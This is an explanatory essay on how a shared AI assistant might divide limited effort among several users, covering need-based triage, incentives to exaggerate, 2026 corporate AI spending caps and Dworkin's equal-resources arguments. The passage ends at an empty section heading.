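# Fixed entitlements versus need-based allocation for AI assistants that serve many people

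## The choice between equal shares and allocation by need

An AI assistant that serves several people at once, such as the members of a research group, a company department or a household, has to divide scarce resources among them. These might be tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), computing time, hours of an agent's work, or places in a queue. The people and organisations the assistant acts for are its principals. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different owners, adds that an agent is accountable to its principals.

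An assistant that serves many people can divide its effort by fixed entitlement or by need. Under a fixed entitlement, each principal holds a share of the effort, or a budget with which to claim it, before anyone has said what they currently need. Under need-based allocation, or triage, the assistant assesses how much each request matters or how much work it requires, and divides its effort accordingly. Triage takes account of the fact that one person's request may matter far more than another's, which fixed entitlements ignore. But much of the information about a request comes from the person making it, who benefits if it looks important. That person therefore has a reason to exaggerate, reporting more need, urgency or demand than they have in order to receive more.

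Giving everyone a separate assistant does not obviously help. *Worse Together* (2026) compared separate agents with a single coordinator in four environments and found that the separate agents often did worse. But a single coordinator has to choose whom to serve. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a roadmap for allocating shared research computing, assumes that users will exaggerate whenever priority depends on self-declared urgency or value.

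### Six units of effort a day

Suppose an assistant has 6 units of effort a day and three principals. Ana has a large job that can use up to 4 units, and each unit is worth 5 to her. Ben and Chloe each have a small job that can use up to 2 units, and each unit is worth 1 to them. Effort beyond those limits has no value. Together the three could use 8 units, so at least one of them must get less than they could use.

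Equal shares give each person 2 units. Ana gets 2 × 5 = 10, Ben and Chloe get 2 × 1 = 2 each, and the total is 14. If the assistant knows everyone's true needs and does the most valuable work first, Ana gets all 4 units she can use, worth 20. Ben and Chloe split the remaining 2 units, worth 1 to each, so the same 6 units produce a total of 22, which is 57% more than under equal shares.

### What "need" means

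The figure of 22 depends on defining need as how much a person gains from the effort. Need can also mean how much effort the task takes, or how badly off the person is without help. Health economists have argued over these definitions for decades, because health services often promise to allocate by need. Culyer (2001), in *Equity*, defines need as the resources required to exhaust a person's capacity to benefit, and distinguishes it from both the capacity itself and how ill the person is now. In one of Culyer's hypothetical cases, two patients are equally ill and would require the same spending, but treatment can restore one to full health and help the other only modestly. The patients have equal need under Culyer's definition, so allocating by need means spending the same on each, which leaves them less equal in health than before.

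The different readings of need also lead to different totals for Ana, Ben and Chloe. If need is the effort a job takes, the assistant divides its 6 units in the ratio 4:2:2. Ana gets 3 units and the others get 1.5 each, for a total of 15 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 18. If need is how badly off someone is, the assistant must also know how each person is doing. If Ben and Chloe are both far behind in their work and Ana is comfortably ahead, the assistant serves Ben and Chloe first and gives them 2 units each. That leaves 2 for Ana, so the result is the same as an equal split, with a total of 14. An instruction to serve people by need can therefore produce a total of 14, 18 or 22, even when everyone reports honestly.

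Some public services combine the readings of need. *Needs assessment in long-term care* sets out national principles under which a measure's priority rises with the severity of the person's condition and the expected benefit, and falls with the resources it requires. (On Culyer's definition a costlier case is a needier one, so there is disagreement even about whether cost should raise or lower priority.) These principles then have to be weighed against one another, and Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, doubts that any weighting always gives an answer. Suppose one patient has a paralysing spinal injury that treatment would fully cure, another has severe schizophrenia that treatment would help only slightly, and a formula scores their needs as exactly equal. A third patient with the same spinal injury and a bruised shoulder has a slightly greater need than the first,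 so the formula must also rank the third patient's need above the second's. It is hard to believe that a bruise could settle that comparison. Herlitz concludes that sometimes neither need is greater and they are not equal either, which leaves a decision-maker to bring in other principles, impose a ranking or use discretion.

Culyer and Wagstaff (1992), in *Need, equity and equality in health and health care*, found that equal spending per head creates anomalies, as does allocating by need, by initial health or by capacity to benefit. Still, vagueness about need is particularly harmful when a policy relies on people's claims. Davies (2023), in *Medical need and health need*, warns that defining need loosely makes it easier for powerful and well-resourced groups to get their claims accepted. In an office, Ana could cite the size of her job and Chloe the size of her backlog, and both would be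 asking for help based on need.

### Why Ben and Chloe exaggerate

Suppose the assistant now relies on what the three people report and divides its effort in proportion to the units each claims. With honest claims of 4, 2 and 2, Ben gets 6 × 2/8 = 1.5 units, though he can use 2. If he claims 3 while the others stay honest, he gets 6 × 3/9 = 2. Chloe's share drops from 1.5 to 1.33, so she has more reason than before to raise her own claim. Once both inflate their claims, a claim of 3 no longer gets either of them 2 units. A larger claim never reduces the claimant's share, and receiving more effort than they can use does them no harm, so both may as well claim the whole day's 6 units.

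If Ana still claims an honest 4, the claims add up to 16. Ana gets 6 × 4/16 = 1.5 units, worth 7.5. Ben and Chloe get 6 × 6/16 = 2.25 units each, use 2 and waste the rest. The total value is 7.5 + 2 + 2 = 11.5, less than the 14 that equal shares would have produced. Compared with the honest division, Ben and Chloe each gain 0.5 and Ana loses 7.5. Ana can recover part of her loss by claiming 6 as well. Everyone then gets 6 × 6/18 = 2 units, the same as under equal shares, and the total returns to 14.

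| How the assistant divides 6 units | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Most valuable work first, honest reports | 4 | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| In proportion to claims of 4, 2 and 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 18 |
| In proportion to claims of 4, 6 and 6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 11.5 |
| In proportion to claims of 6, 6 and 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The problem remains if people report value instead of quantity. If Ben alone says that his units are worth 6 each, he takes 2, Ana takes 4 and Chloe gets nothing. The total is still 22, but Ben has taken a unit from Chloe. If Chloe says the same, she and Ben take 2 units each, Ana gets the last 2, and the total falls to 14. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem with priority lanes on a motorway in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*.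 On any single day, trying to allocate access by urgency, which only the drivers know, leads them all to report the maximum.

When capacity is short, retailers will likewise order more than they need from their suppliers under a broad class of allocation rules, as Lariviere and Cachon (1999) show in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*. But in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation*, Lariviere and Cachon point out a risk that discourages this: a retailer who has padded an order receives too much if capacity turns out to be ample. Ben runs no such risk, since he doesn't have to store an assistant's surplus effort.

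Ben and Chloe may be honest, or may not want to annoy Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also notes that voters who could benefit from misreporting often lack the information and computing power to work out how. This is less reassuring here than in elections, because people can claim the maximum without knowing what anyone else wants.

### Terms for what goes wrong

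A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Fixed shares of 2 units are strategy-proof because reports have no effect on them. Proportional division is not strategy-proof, as Ben's claim of 3 showed.

A rule is incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is each person's best choice given stated assumptions about the others, usually that they are truthful too. This is a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness. Suppose the assistant can check Ana's claim, and knows that Ben and Chloe have jobs of the same size but not what that size is. It divides effort in proportion to claims, but gives Ben and Chloe nothing on a day when their claims differ. If both jobs are of size 2 and Chloe claims 2, Ben does best by claiming 2. If she claims 6 instead, he does best by claiming 6. The rule is therefore incentive-compatible on the assumption that the others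 are honest, but it is not strategy-proof, and it would probably fail once Ben and Chloe could talk and agree to inflate their claims.

An allocation is Pareto efficient if no change to it can help one person without hurting another. The outcome worth 11.5 is not efficient, because Ben and Chloe each hold a quarter of a unit that they cannot use, and giving both quarters to Ana would raise her from 7.5 to 10 without hurting either of them. Equal shares are efficient, because giving Ana more would take effort that Ben or Chloe is using. Truthful triage is efficient too. Pareto efficiency therefore gives no basis for choosing between these two outcomes, worth 14 and 22. *Efficiency, Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care* (Culyer, 2015) illustrates this with two groups of patients who are alike except that one lives in remote mountains and costs five times as much to treat. Efficient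 plans exist that favour either group, and choosing among them means choosing between ideas of fairness.

An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Equal shares are envy-free, but truthful triage is not, because Ben gets 1 unit and would prefer Ana's 4, of which he could use 2.

Strategy-proofness and efficiency are hard to combine with responsiveness to need. Elokda and colleagues cite a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980, which covers one-off decisions with at least three possible allocations, no payments, and no restrictions on how people value the allocations. Under those conditions, the only strategy-proof rules that always give Pareto efficient results are random dictatorships, which draw a person by lottery, give them their favourite outcome, and consult a second person only to break ties. In the narrower setting where each person cares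 only about their own share and has an ideal amount, a rule can set a common cap on what anyone receives. *Strategy‐proofness, tops‐only, and the uniform rule* (2012) identifies this as the only efficient and envy-free rule that meets even a weak form of strategy-proofness. With Ana, Ben and Chloe, however, that cap is 2 units each, so the rule does not achieve the 8 further points of value. Lariviere and Cachon found a similar limit among retailers. Some rules induce them to order exactly what they need, but no such rule maximises their total profit.

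### Adding up value when nobody pays

The totals of 14 and 22 assume that one point represents the same amount of value for Ana as for Ben. When people pay, money supplies a common unit, and Elokda and colleagues note that money makes it possible to design rules that are strategy-proof and Pareto efficient without being dictatorial. But willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as urgency, which is how American toll lanes got the nickname "Lexus lanes". An assistant that is free to its users doesn't have even this imperfect unit for comparing value between them.

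Suppose Ben scores his work out of 100 while Ana and Chloe score theirs out of 10. Each of his units now counts for 10 instead of 1, so an assistant that maximises the sum will serve him before Ana and leave Chloe with nothing, although his work has not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the exact condition for adding such figures. Let *W*ᵢ be person *i*'s welfare. If we can replace each person's figures with *a*ᵢ*W*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ without losing information, even when the positive number *a*ᵢ differs between people, then the figures share no unit and ranking allocations by their sum is arbitrary. The sum makes sense only if the same *a* applies to everyone.

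Some economists have thought that no such shared unit exists. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who could see no common denominator for the feelings of different minds, and Lionel Robbins held the same view in 1932. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, accepts that observation alone cannot determine how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, but denies that this makes comparison impossible. List compares the problem to translation, where rival dictionaries could fit all the evidence and people still settle on one by convention. People can likewise settle comparisons of welfare by agreeing that certain outcomes matter equally for everyone or by tying welfare to something observable. For example, an employer could count hours saved and treat an hour of Ana's as equal to an hour of Ben's. That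 may well be sensible, but it is a decision about how much each person's time counts. Designers of shared assistants face a similar decision. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, model the assistant as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, with weights that come from outside the model.

Some comparisons in the example don't require a common unit. Moving from the outcome worth 11.5 to equal shares raises Ana from 7.5 to 10 and leaves Ben and Chloe at 2, so exaggeration does harm whatever scale each person uses. Moving from equal shares to truthful triage gives Ana 10 more and takes 1 each from Ben and Chloe, so judging it requires weighing her gain against their losses. Elokda and colleagues prefer Nash welfare, which multiplies people's gains over a baseline instead of adding them, because rescaling one person's figures then doesn't change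 the ranking. If the baseline is having no assistant, equal shares score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and truthful triage scores 20 × 1 × 1 = 20. Equal shares therefore rank higher on Nash welfare, even though truthful triage has the larger sum.

### Budgets between the two policies

Many arrangements are possible between equal daily shares and daily triage. For example, people can save their unused budget instead of losing it at the end of the day, so using it on a trivial request today leaves less for an urgent one later. They save only a claim on future computing time, because Monday's unused time is gone. If Ana saves 2 units on Monday and claims 4 on Tuesday, Ben or Chloe has to make do with less that day.

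Budgets can also be equal or sized by need, whether or not they expire. An organisation could review everyone's work once a quarter and set daily budgets of 4, 1 and 1. That reproduces the triage total of 22 without morning reports, so nobody can gain by exaggerating on the day. Ben and Chloe instead have a strong incentive to exaggerate at the quarterly review, but there is more time then to check what they say. The budgets can also become outdated. If Ana's project ends halfway through the quarter, her 4 units go unused while Ben and Chloe get 1 each, for a total of 2, compared with 4 under equal shares.

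## How companies ration AI use among staff and subscribers

Many companies that urged their staff to use AI in 2025 limited that use in 2026. A change in pricing explains much of the reversal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to sell companies seats at a flat $200 or $40 per user per month. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* explains that those prices only worked while most users consumed a small fraction of what they had paid for. Agents raised usage too far for those prices to work, because they can call a model repeatedly without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic switched to a smaller access fee plus a charge for tokens, so every request now costs the employer money. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* drew on leaked messages and dashboards from half a dozen companies, and found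 at least one case where AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month.

### Leaderboards that rewarded consumption

Some employers had made the problem worse. Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Staff responded by using tokens just to show up on the dashboards, a habit that became known as "tokenmaxxing". This is more wasteful than the exaggeration in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, because Ben only had to claim units he didn't need, while an employee climbing a leaderboard has to use them.

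By mid-June 2026, both Amazon and Meta had dropped their leaderboards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta was also reining in staff spending on tools from Anthropic and other companies, and that AT&T had begun to limit some employees' access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Microsoft executive Jay Parikh told staff in a memo that tokenmaxxing was not the goal.

A milder form of the incentive remains whenever past use helps determine future access. The consulting firm Accenture tells staff that it periodically reviews their Claude licences and considers "usage patterns" among other things. An employee who expects to need Claude later might therefore keep their usage up during a quiet period to avoid losing the licence.

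### The limits

The policies that followed fall into four types. A fixed share gives each person the same allowance, with no way to get more. A base plus approved extra gives each person an allowance and lets them request more. A common pool lets everyone draw on one budget, and a group budget lets the members of a single team share one.

| Who | Limit in 2026 | Rough monthly equivalent per person | Type |
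|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each coding tool | $1,500 per tool | Base plus approved extra |
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $4,200 | Base plus approved extra |
| Apple, some teams (planned) | $25 a day | $525 | Base plus approved extra |
| Tesla (planned) | $200 a week | $870 | Fixed share |
| Walmart | A set number of tokens | Not public | Fixed share |
| Accenture | $29 a month, then charged to a project | $29 before charging | Base plus approved extra |
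| Citi | One pool, with the costliest models switched off | None | Common pool |
| Claude Enterprise customers | One budget per team, if they choose | Set by the customer | Group budget |

(The monthly figures for Apple assume 21 working days.)

Uber set its cap after spending its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that the limit covers only agentic coding software, such as Cursor and Claude Code, and that spending on one tool does not reduce the budget for another. An engineer can therefore split $3,000 of work between two tools, but needs a manager to approve an exception to do the same work in one. Willison calculates that two tools at the full cap would cost $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for an Uber software engineer in the US.

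Apple limits AI spending by the day. In October 2026 it cut the cap to $200 for some engineers, and it plans to go as low as $100 for some of them, a cap that many groups outside engineering already have. Tilo (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds in *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* that some teams will get as little as $25 and that anyone who needs more must ask senior leadership. Over a month, Apple's $200 a day allows far more spending than Uber's cap. It is stricter for someone whose work comes in bursts, because a job that needs $1,000 of tokens in one day fits within Uber's monthly limit but would take five days at Apple.

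Tesla and Walmart seem to have chosen simple fixed limits. PYMNTS's *Tesla Pumps Brakes on In-House AI Usage* (2026) reports Tesla's planned $200 weekly limit on AI use. Walmart used to give staff unlimited tokens for its in-house agent, Code Puppy, but now gives them a set number, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Caps AI Coding Costs After Exhausting Annual Budget*.

Citi pools its AI credits across the whole bank and has restricted which models staff can use, according to 404 Media's account, summarised in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026). The bank first warned staff that people with heavier workflows draw more from the shared pool, and asked them to keep the stronger models for harder work such as reasoning about software architecture. When its supplier moved from flat subscriptions to billing by use, Citi switched off Claude Opus 4.6, Claude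 Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It made the change on 24 June, telling employees that these models had driven most of the rise in consumption.

Accenture disputes the most widely reported figure. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report, describes an internal announcement that from 1 October the company would centrally fund only $29 of Claude use per person per month. Staff who go over that must find a project or team to pay. Those on a Premium plan get $250 of tokens a week, but many employees aren't on it, and some who were spending $500 or more a month began asking for an upgrade. According to *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), an opinion article written with Joe Mohen, Accenture says it is incorrect to report a firm limit on its people's access to AI tools. The objection is partly fair, because the $29 limits central funding rather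 than use, but for an employee who can't find a project willing to pay, it is in effect a limit on use.

### What each rule does to light and heavy users

People in the same company differ widely in how much AI they use. About 350 US employees of Microsoft reported their AI use in an internal spreadsheet for sharing pay details. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* gives the median as around $300 a month and the highest figure as $28,000 in 28 days, which may be a mistake. The reports were voluntary and cover a tiny part of a workforce of more than 223,000, so they are weak evidence of Microsoft's average. Still, they suggest that a budget based on a department's typical use could be far off for some employees. The median was $975 in CoreAI, the AI engineering division, and only $134 in Customer and Partner Solutions, where the person who reported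 $28,000 worked.

An example shows how the four types of policy treat such differences. Suppose a light user would spend $6 a month, Cohen and Mohen's estimate for an office worker who asks 30 questions a day, and two heavy users would each spend $800. One heavy user is building a tool that several clients will use, while the other repeatedly uses an expensive model to turn documents into slides that nobody reads.

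| Policy | Light user | Heavy user, valuable work | Heavy user, wasteful work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of $29 | $6 | $29 | $29 | $64 |
| Fixed share of $1,500 | $6 | $800 | $800 | $1,606 |
| Common pool of $900, everyone spends at a steady pace | $3 | $448 | $448 | $900 |
| Common pool of $900, wasteful user rushes | $1 | $170 | $729 | $900 |
| $29 base, extra for valuable work only | $6 | $800 | $29 | $835 |
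| Two group budgets of $450, wasteful user in the other team | $6 | $444 | $450 | $900 |

A fixed share gives both heavy users the same limit. At $29, it stops nearly all the waste but also nearly all the valuable work, and at $1,500 it stops neither. The light user has enough at either limit.

The common pool is worse for the light user, who loses access when the money runs out, about 17 days into the month. It also gives more to whoever spends faster. If the wasteful user works at a pace that would use up the $800 in a week, the pool is empty on the seventh day and the valuable project has had $170, even if everyone is honest. Switching off the most expensive models, as Citi did, makes the pool last longer, but it takes those models away from both the slides and the work that most needs them.

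A base plus approved extra gives by far the best result in the table, but it is the only row that depends on somebody knowing which work is valuable. The wasteful user can also apply for extra. If the manager believes both applications, the total returns to $1,606, and if the manager believes neither, it falls to $64. There may also be little time to check. Accenture says that in some of its environments, hundreds of requests to lift individual limits arrive each day. Reviewing 300 requests at five minutes each would take 25 hours.

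Charging the extra use to a project moves that decision to someone who has to pay for it from their own budget and probably knows the work. This should discourage waste. The approach suits shared work less well, because people don't want to charge their own project for something that benefits others. One Accenture employee who complained about the change was using $500 to $1,000 worth of AI a month to build and test a product for multiple clients.

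Group budgets limit the damage from waste to one team. In the example, the valuable project gets $444 instead of $170 when the wasteful user draws on a different budget. But one team's money can go unused while another team runs out. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announced this option on 28 October, along with a tool that could help decide who needs more. Claude analyses a sample of a team's transcripts, groups the work into streams and shows what each one cost and produced. An administrator with billing permission can then raise somebody's limit from the report. Records of work are harder to game than requests, though staff who know about the reports could still make routine work look ambitious.

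### The argument over flat rations

Cohen and Mohen think companies should compare what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI, rather than ask how many tokens each employee should get. One of their portfolio companies was quoted $60,000 for a new website. Three people from its business team, who had never built a website, made one in three days with a few hundred dollars of tokens. An allowance of $29 each would have given them $87 in total.

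Uneven spending is another argument against a low flat ration. Accenture found that in nearly every deployment it examined, fewer than 10% of users and workflows accounted for the vast majority of the bill. If 90 of 100 employees spend $6 a month each and the other ten spend $800 each, the total is $8,540, and the ten account for 94% of it. A cap of $29 per person cuts the total to $830, and all of the savings come from those ten people. A low flat ration therefore mainly restricts heavy users, without considering what they use the AI for.

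The case for limiting each person's AI use is that a shared budget can run out early. Uber's annual budget lasted four months, and Landymore mentions an unnamed company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. If a company sets a yearly budget without individual limits, heavy use early in the year leaves less money for people who need it later. Cohen and Mohen reply that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. Their evidence is a handful of successes from their own businesses, and the cost they give for a website leaves out nine days of staff time. An Uber executive, by contrast, said that AI was not producing clear productivity gains relative to its cost. Willison calls Uber's cap a rational response and much more sensible than leaderboards.

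The reply justifies having some limit, but it is a much weaker argument for a low one. A $1,500 limit with exceptions leaves far more room for unusual work than a $29 limit would without them.

A company could instead ration by job, giving engineers more than everyone else. Job titles are easy to check and hard to exaggerate. In leaked audio in 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, Justice Kwak, who leads Accenture's strategy for AI agents, says non-engineers were driving much of the firm's token use. Converting PDFs into slides was one of the main examples, and ITPro's *What we’re seeing right now is just rapid escalation* reports that Accenture told some staff to stop using AI for such basic tasks. But the people who built the $60,000 website for a few hundred dollars weren't engineers either, so job titles are a poor guide to whose work is worth paying for.

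### Subscriptions and resale

Companies also ration use among individual subscribers. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for its paid Claude plans, to take effect on 28 August, and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Some customers had been running Claude Code around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 monthly plan. Others were sharing accounts or reselling access, against Anthropic's rules.

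Anthropic's plans already had limits that reset every five hours, but these favoured continuous use. A week contains more than 33 of these periods. Someone who works office hours might use ten, while an agent running day and night can use them all. A weekly limit narrows that gap without requiring Anthropic to judge whose work is more important.

Resale is tempting because a subscription can be worth much more than it costs. In June 2026 Willison was using about $1,000 of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, on $100 plans. A subscriber with the same allowance who needed only $100 of it could sell the other $900 at half price, for $450. The buyer would also gain, but the provider would lose because it set the price expecting many subscribers to leave much of their allowance unused.

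### Universal basic compute

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wondered whether the future might hold "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would be entitled to a share of a future model's computing capacity, which they could use, resell or donate to something like cancer research.

Such a share would be a fixed entitlement, but trading would let people adjust for differences in need. The light user in the example could sell almost all of it, and a heavy user could buy more. Nobody would gain by exaggerating their need. The operator would have to plan for every share to be used in full, because people would sell what they didn't want. The drawback, as with "Lexus lanes", is that shares would tend to go to people who can pay.

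Altman returned to the idea in July 2025 on Theo Von's podcast, this time speaking of giving people an ownership share in what AI produces. He raised the possibility of dividing part of the world's output of tokens equally among everyone, and people could again sell what they didn't want. Someone who sold their whole share every year to pay the rent would end up with money and no computing, which is close to the basic income Altman had contrasted with his idea.

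## Equal purchasing power on Dworkin's island

Altman's universal basic compute would give everyone an equal share of compute and let them trade it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a moral case for something similar in 1981, in the second of two essays titled "What Is Equality?" He imagines shipwreck survivors with little hope of rescue who reach an uninhabited island with varied resources. No one has a prior right to anything there, so they agree to divide it equally, and then have to decide what an equal division is.

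A division into identical piles can still be unfair. Suppose one survivor trades everything on the island for plovers' eggs and claret, then gives everyone the same amount of each. Nobody envies anyone else's pile, but a survivor who hates plovers' eggs can fairly complain that a different division would have suited them better.

Dworkin's solution is an auction. Everyone gets the same number of clamshells, which are artificial credits because nobody wants them for their own sake. An auctioneer proposes a price for each item, anyone may ask to split an item into smaller lots, and prices move until every lot has exactly one buyer. The resulting bundles are envy-free, which Dworkin calls passing the envy test. (Economists call the result a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, and the Wharton business school later allocated courses by a version of it.)

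The argument that this treats the survivors as equals has five premises:

1. Whoever divides the resources owes each survivor equal concern.
2. Equal concern means devoting an equal share of resources to each person's life, and leaving them to decide how to live it.
3. The size of a share is its opportunity cost, or what other people give up by not having it.
4. The auction measures that cost, because the price of a lot depends on what others would pay for it.
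5. Since everyone has the same number of shells, everyone's bundle costs the others the same. Anyone who preferred another bundle could have bid for it.

The survivors will still own different things, and some will be happier than others.

### Expensive tastes

Critics most often dispute the second premise. Its main rival is equality of welfare, which would divide resources so that everyone ends up equally satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) gives the standard objection that people who have developed a taste for oysters and fine wine would receive more than people who are content with less, which most of us find unjust.

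In the auction, people with such a taste pay for it out of their own equal share. Suppose Dora, Eli and Fay have 100 shells each, and the island has 60 plovers' eggs and 300 fish. Dora eats only eggs. Eli and Fay eat both, and value an egg as much as five fish. The auction settles at half a shell for a fish and 2.5 shells for an egg, so Dora buys 40 eggs, while Eli and Fay each buy 10 eggs and 150 fish. To Eli, Dora's 40 eggs are worth 200 fish, the same as his own 150 fish and 10 eggs, so he has no reason to envy her.

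If Dora needs all 60 eggs to be as content as the others, equality of welfare favours giving her the other 20. Eli and Fay would then each lose food worth 50 fish to them. Dworkin rejects this transfer because "people should pay the price of the life they have decided to lead" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*). Dora's taste is expensive only because Eli and Fay like eggs too; otherwise, she could have had all 60.

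That dependence on other people's wishes is also a weakness in the argument. Dora may have chosen to like eggs, but she didn't choose how many other people would want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who takes up recreational driving when petrol looks likely to stay cheap, and then the price soars. She controlled her taste but not its cost, so she has "bad price luck". The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought such luck could justify compensation. For Dworkin, a price that reflects what others want is part of what makes a share equal, so protecting Dora from it would give her more than her share.

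Many tastes aren't chosen. People don't choose their religion in any simple sense either, yet it would be odd to compensate believers for the guilt it causes them. Cohen's explanation is that believers wouldn't give up the commitment if they could, so its burdens aren't bad luck. Dworkin similarly distinguishes tastes people endorse from cravings they wish they didn't have, and treats the cravings more like disabilities.

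### Disability and hypothetical insurance

People with equal numbers of shells can still have very unequal lives. If a blind survivor needs an aid that costs 60 shells, she has 40 left for everything else while the others have 100. She may not envy anyone's bundle of goods, but she would prefer another survivor's goods and eyesight together.

One response would be to give her shells until her life is as good as anyone else's. Dworkin rejects this because for some disabilities no amount would be enough, and the payments could consume everything the others have. He asks instead how much insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk. For 100 survivors with 100 shells each, the method runs as follows:

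1. Everyone imagines knowing their own ambitions, and that five of the 100 will be blind, but not which five. Each therefore faces a 5% risk.
2. Each person decides how much cover to buy. The insurer makes no profit, so a promise of 40 shells costs 40 × 0.05 = 2 shells.
3. Whoever runs the scheme estimates how much cover the average person would choose. Suppose it is 40 shells.
4. The scheme collects the 2-shell premium from all 100 people as a tax, which raises 200 shells.
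5. It pays 40 shells to each of the five people who are actually blind.

The five now have 138 shells each and everyone else has 98. After buying the aid, each of the five has 78 left instead of 40, so the gap with the others has shrunk from 60 shells to 20. Insurance paying 60 shells would have closed the gap for a premium of 3, but the method doesn't guarantee that people would buy it. They would almost certainly refuse to insure against needing an aid that costs 1,500 shells, because the premium would be 75.

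Hypothetical insurance therefore turns some needs into a larger fixed entitlement. (Feeding America, a network of American food banks, also gives larger budgets to food banks that face more need.) A blind survivor doesn't have to argue that each purchase is urgent, and once her entitlement is set, she gains nothing by exaggerating her needs. People still have a reason to exaggerate when eligibility is decided, since a false claim of blindness is worth 40 shells.

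Expensive tastes get no such payment. In Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, people would insure against blindness but not against a taste for plovers' eggs. Few people regard their own tastes as a misfortune, and an insurer would be wary of a policy that paid anyone who cultivated an expensive one.

Dworkin (1993) applied the same idea to medicine in *Justice in the Distribution of Health Care*. He imagines a society where wealth is fairly distributed, everyone knows what a good doctor knows about treatments, and nobody knows their own chances of falling ill. The just amount to spend on health care is whatever those people would choose to spend. According to a Cato Institute article, Dworkin expects most of them to leave some treatments uncovered, such as indefinite life support in a persistent vegetative state. He prefers this method to rationing by need partly because "need"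 is so ambiguous, the same problem that led to three different allocations for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

### Objections to the insurance scheme

Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* discusses the objection that nobody chose this insurance. Real insurance binds people because they agreed to it, so imaginary insurance can't bind them. Dworkin can concede this and still use the imaginary purchase to measure how much compensation people are owed, because the duty to compensate them comes from equal concern.

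That answer doesn't help someone for whom the amount is too small. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) points out that the average policy may not cover what a disabled person needs. In the example, the blind survivors remain 20 shells behind because their payout matches the cover the average sighted person would have bought. Dworkin replies that people would spend only so much on protecting themselves, and that a scheme that took more would leave everyone with a life they would have liked less in advance. He therefore treats the remaining gap as a consequence of giving everyone's ambitions equal importance. This seems reasonable for an aid that costs 1,500 shells, but much less so for one that costs 60.

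Dworkin's work also gave rise to luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for people to be worse off through no choice or fault of their own. *Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2024) credits him with its first account, although he later disowned the label. Dworkin distinguishes brute luck, such as a genetic disease, from option luck, the outcome of a deliberate gamble, and would compensate people only for brute luck. *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (Fleurbaey, 2006) replies that nobody should be held responsible for being lucky or unlucky. On Fleurbaey's view, justice requires us to help a motorcyclist who is seriously injured after knowingly riding without a helmet. Defenders of Dworkin say we may owe the rider charity, but justice doesn't require careful people to pay for the gamble.

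Elizabeth Anderson and other relational egalitarians object to asking whether people are to blame for their hardship. They think equality is about how people relate to one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their worry that such investigations lead to intrusive and humiliating scrutiny.

### Scanlon on urgency

Dworkin measures the insurance payment by what people would want. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) doubts that wants are the right measure of what we owe each other. He calls a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it rests solely on their preferences, and objective otherwise. His best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but his claim on others for help building it is weaker than his claim for help getting enough to eat.

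Dworkin can agree with Scanlon about the monument, since the man gets no extra shells for it, but they differ over insurance. If the average survivor were reckless and would buy hardly any insurance against blindness, Dworkin's method would pay a blind person hardly anything, while an objective standard like Scanlon's could still count the aid as urgent.

If an assistant follows Scanlon's view, the strength of Ben's desire doesn't count. He therefore gains nothing by exaggerating how much his slides mean to him, though he could still lie about what they are for.

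It is hard to say where an objective standard comes from. Scanlon admits that the reasons for using one seem inconclusive and possibly circular. We might say that food is more urgent than a monument because people are entitled to ask for food, and then that they are entitled to ask for it because it is more urgent. Scanlon considers treating the standard as a convention that people with different preferences can accept as a basis for justifying claims to one another. This avoids the circularity, but a group's members must then agree on the standard, and a minority whose projects rank low may not agree.

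### Broome on claims and lotteries

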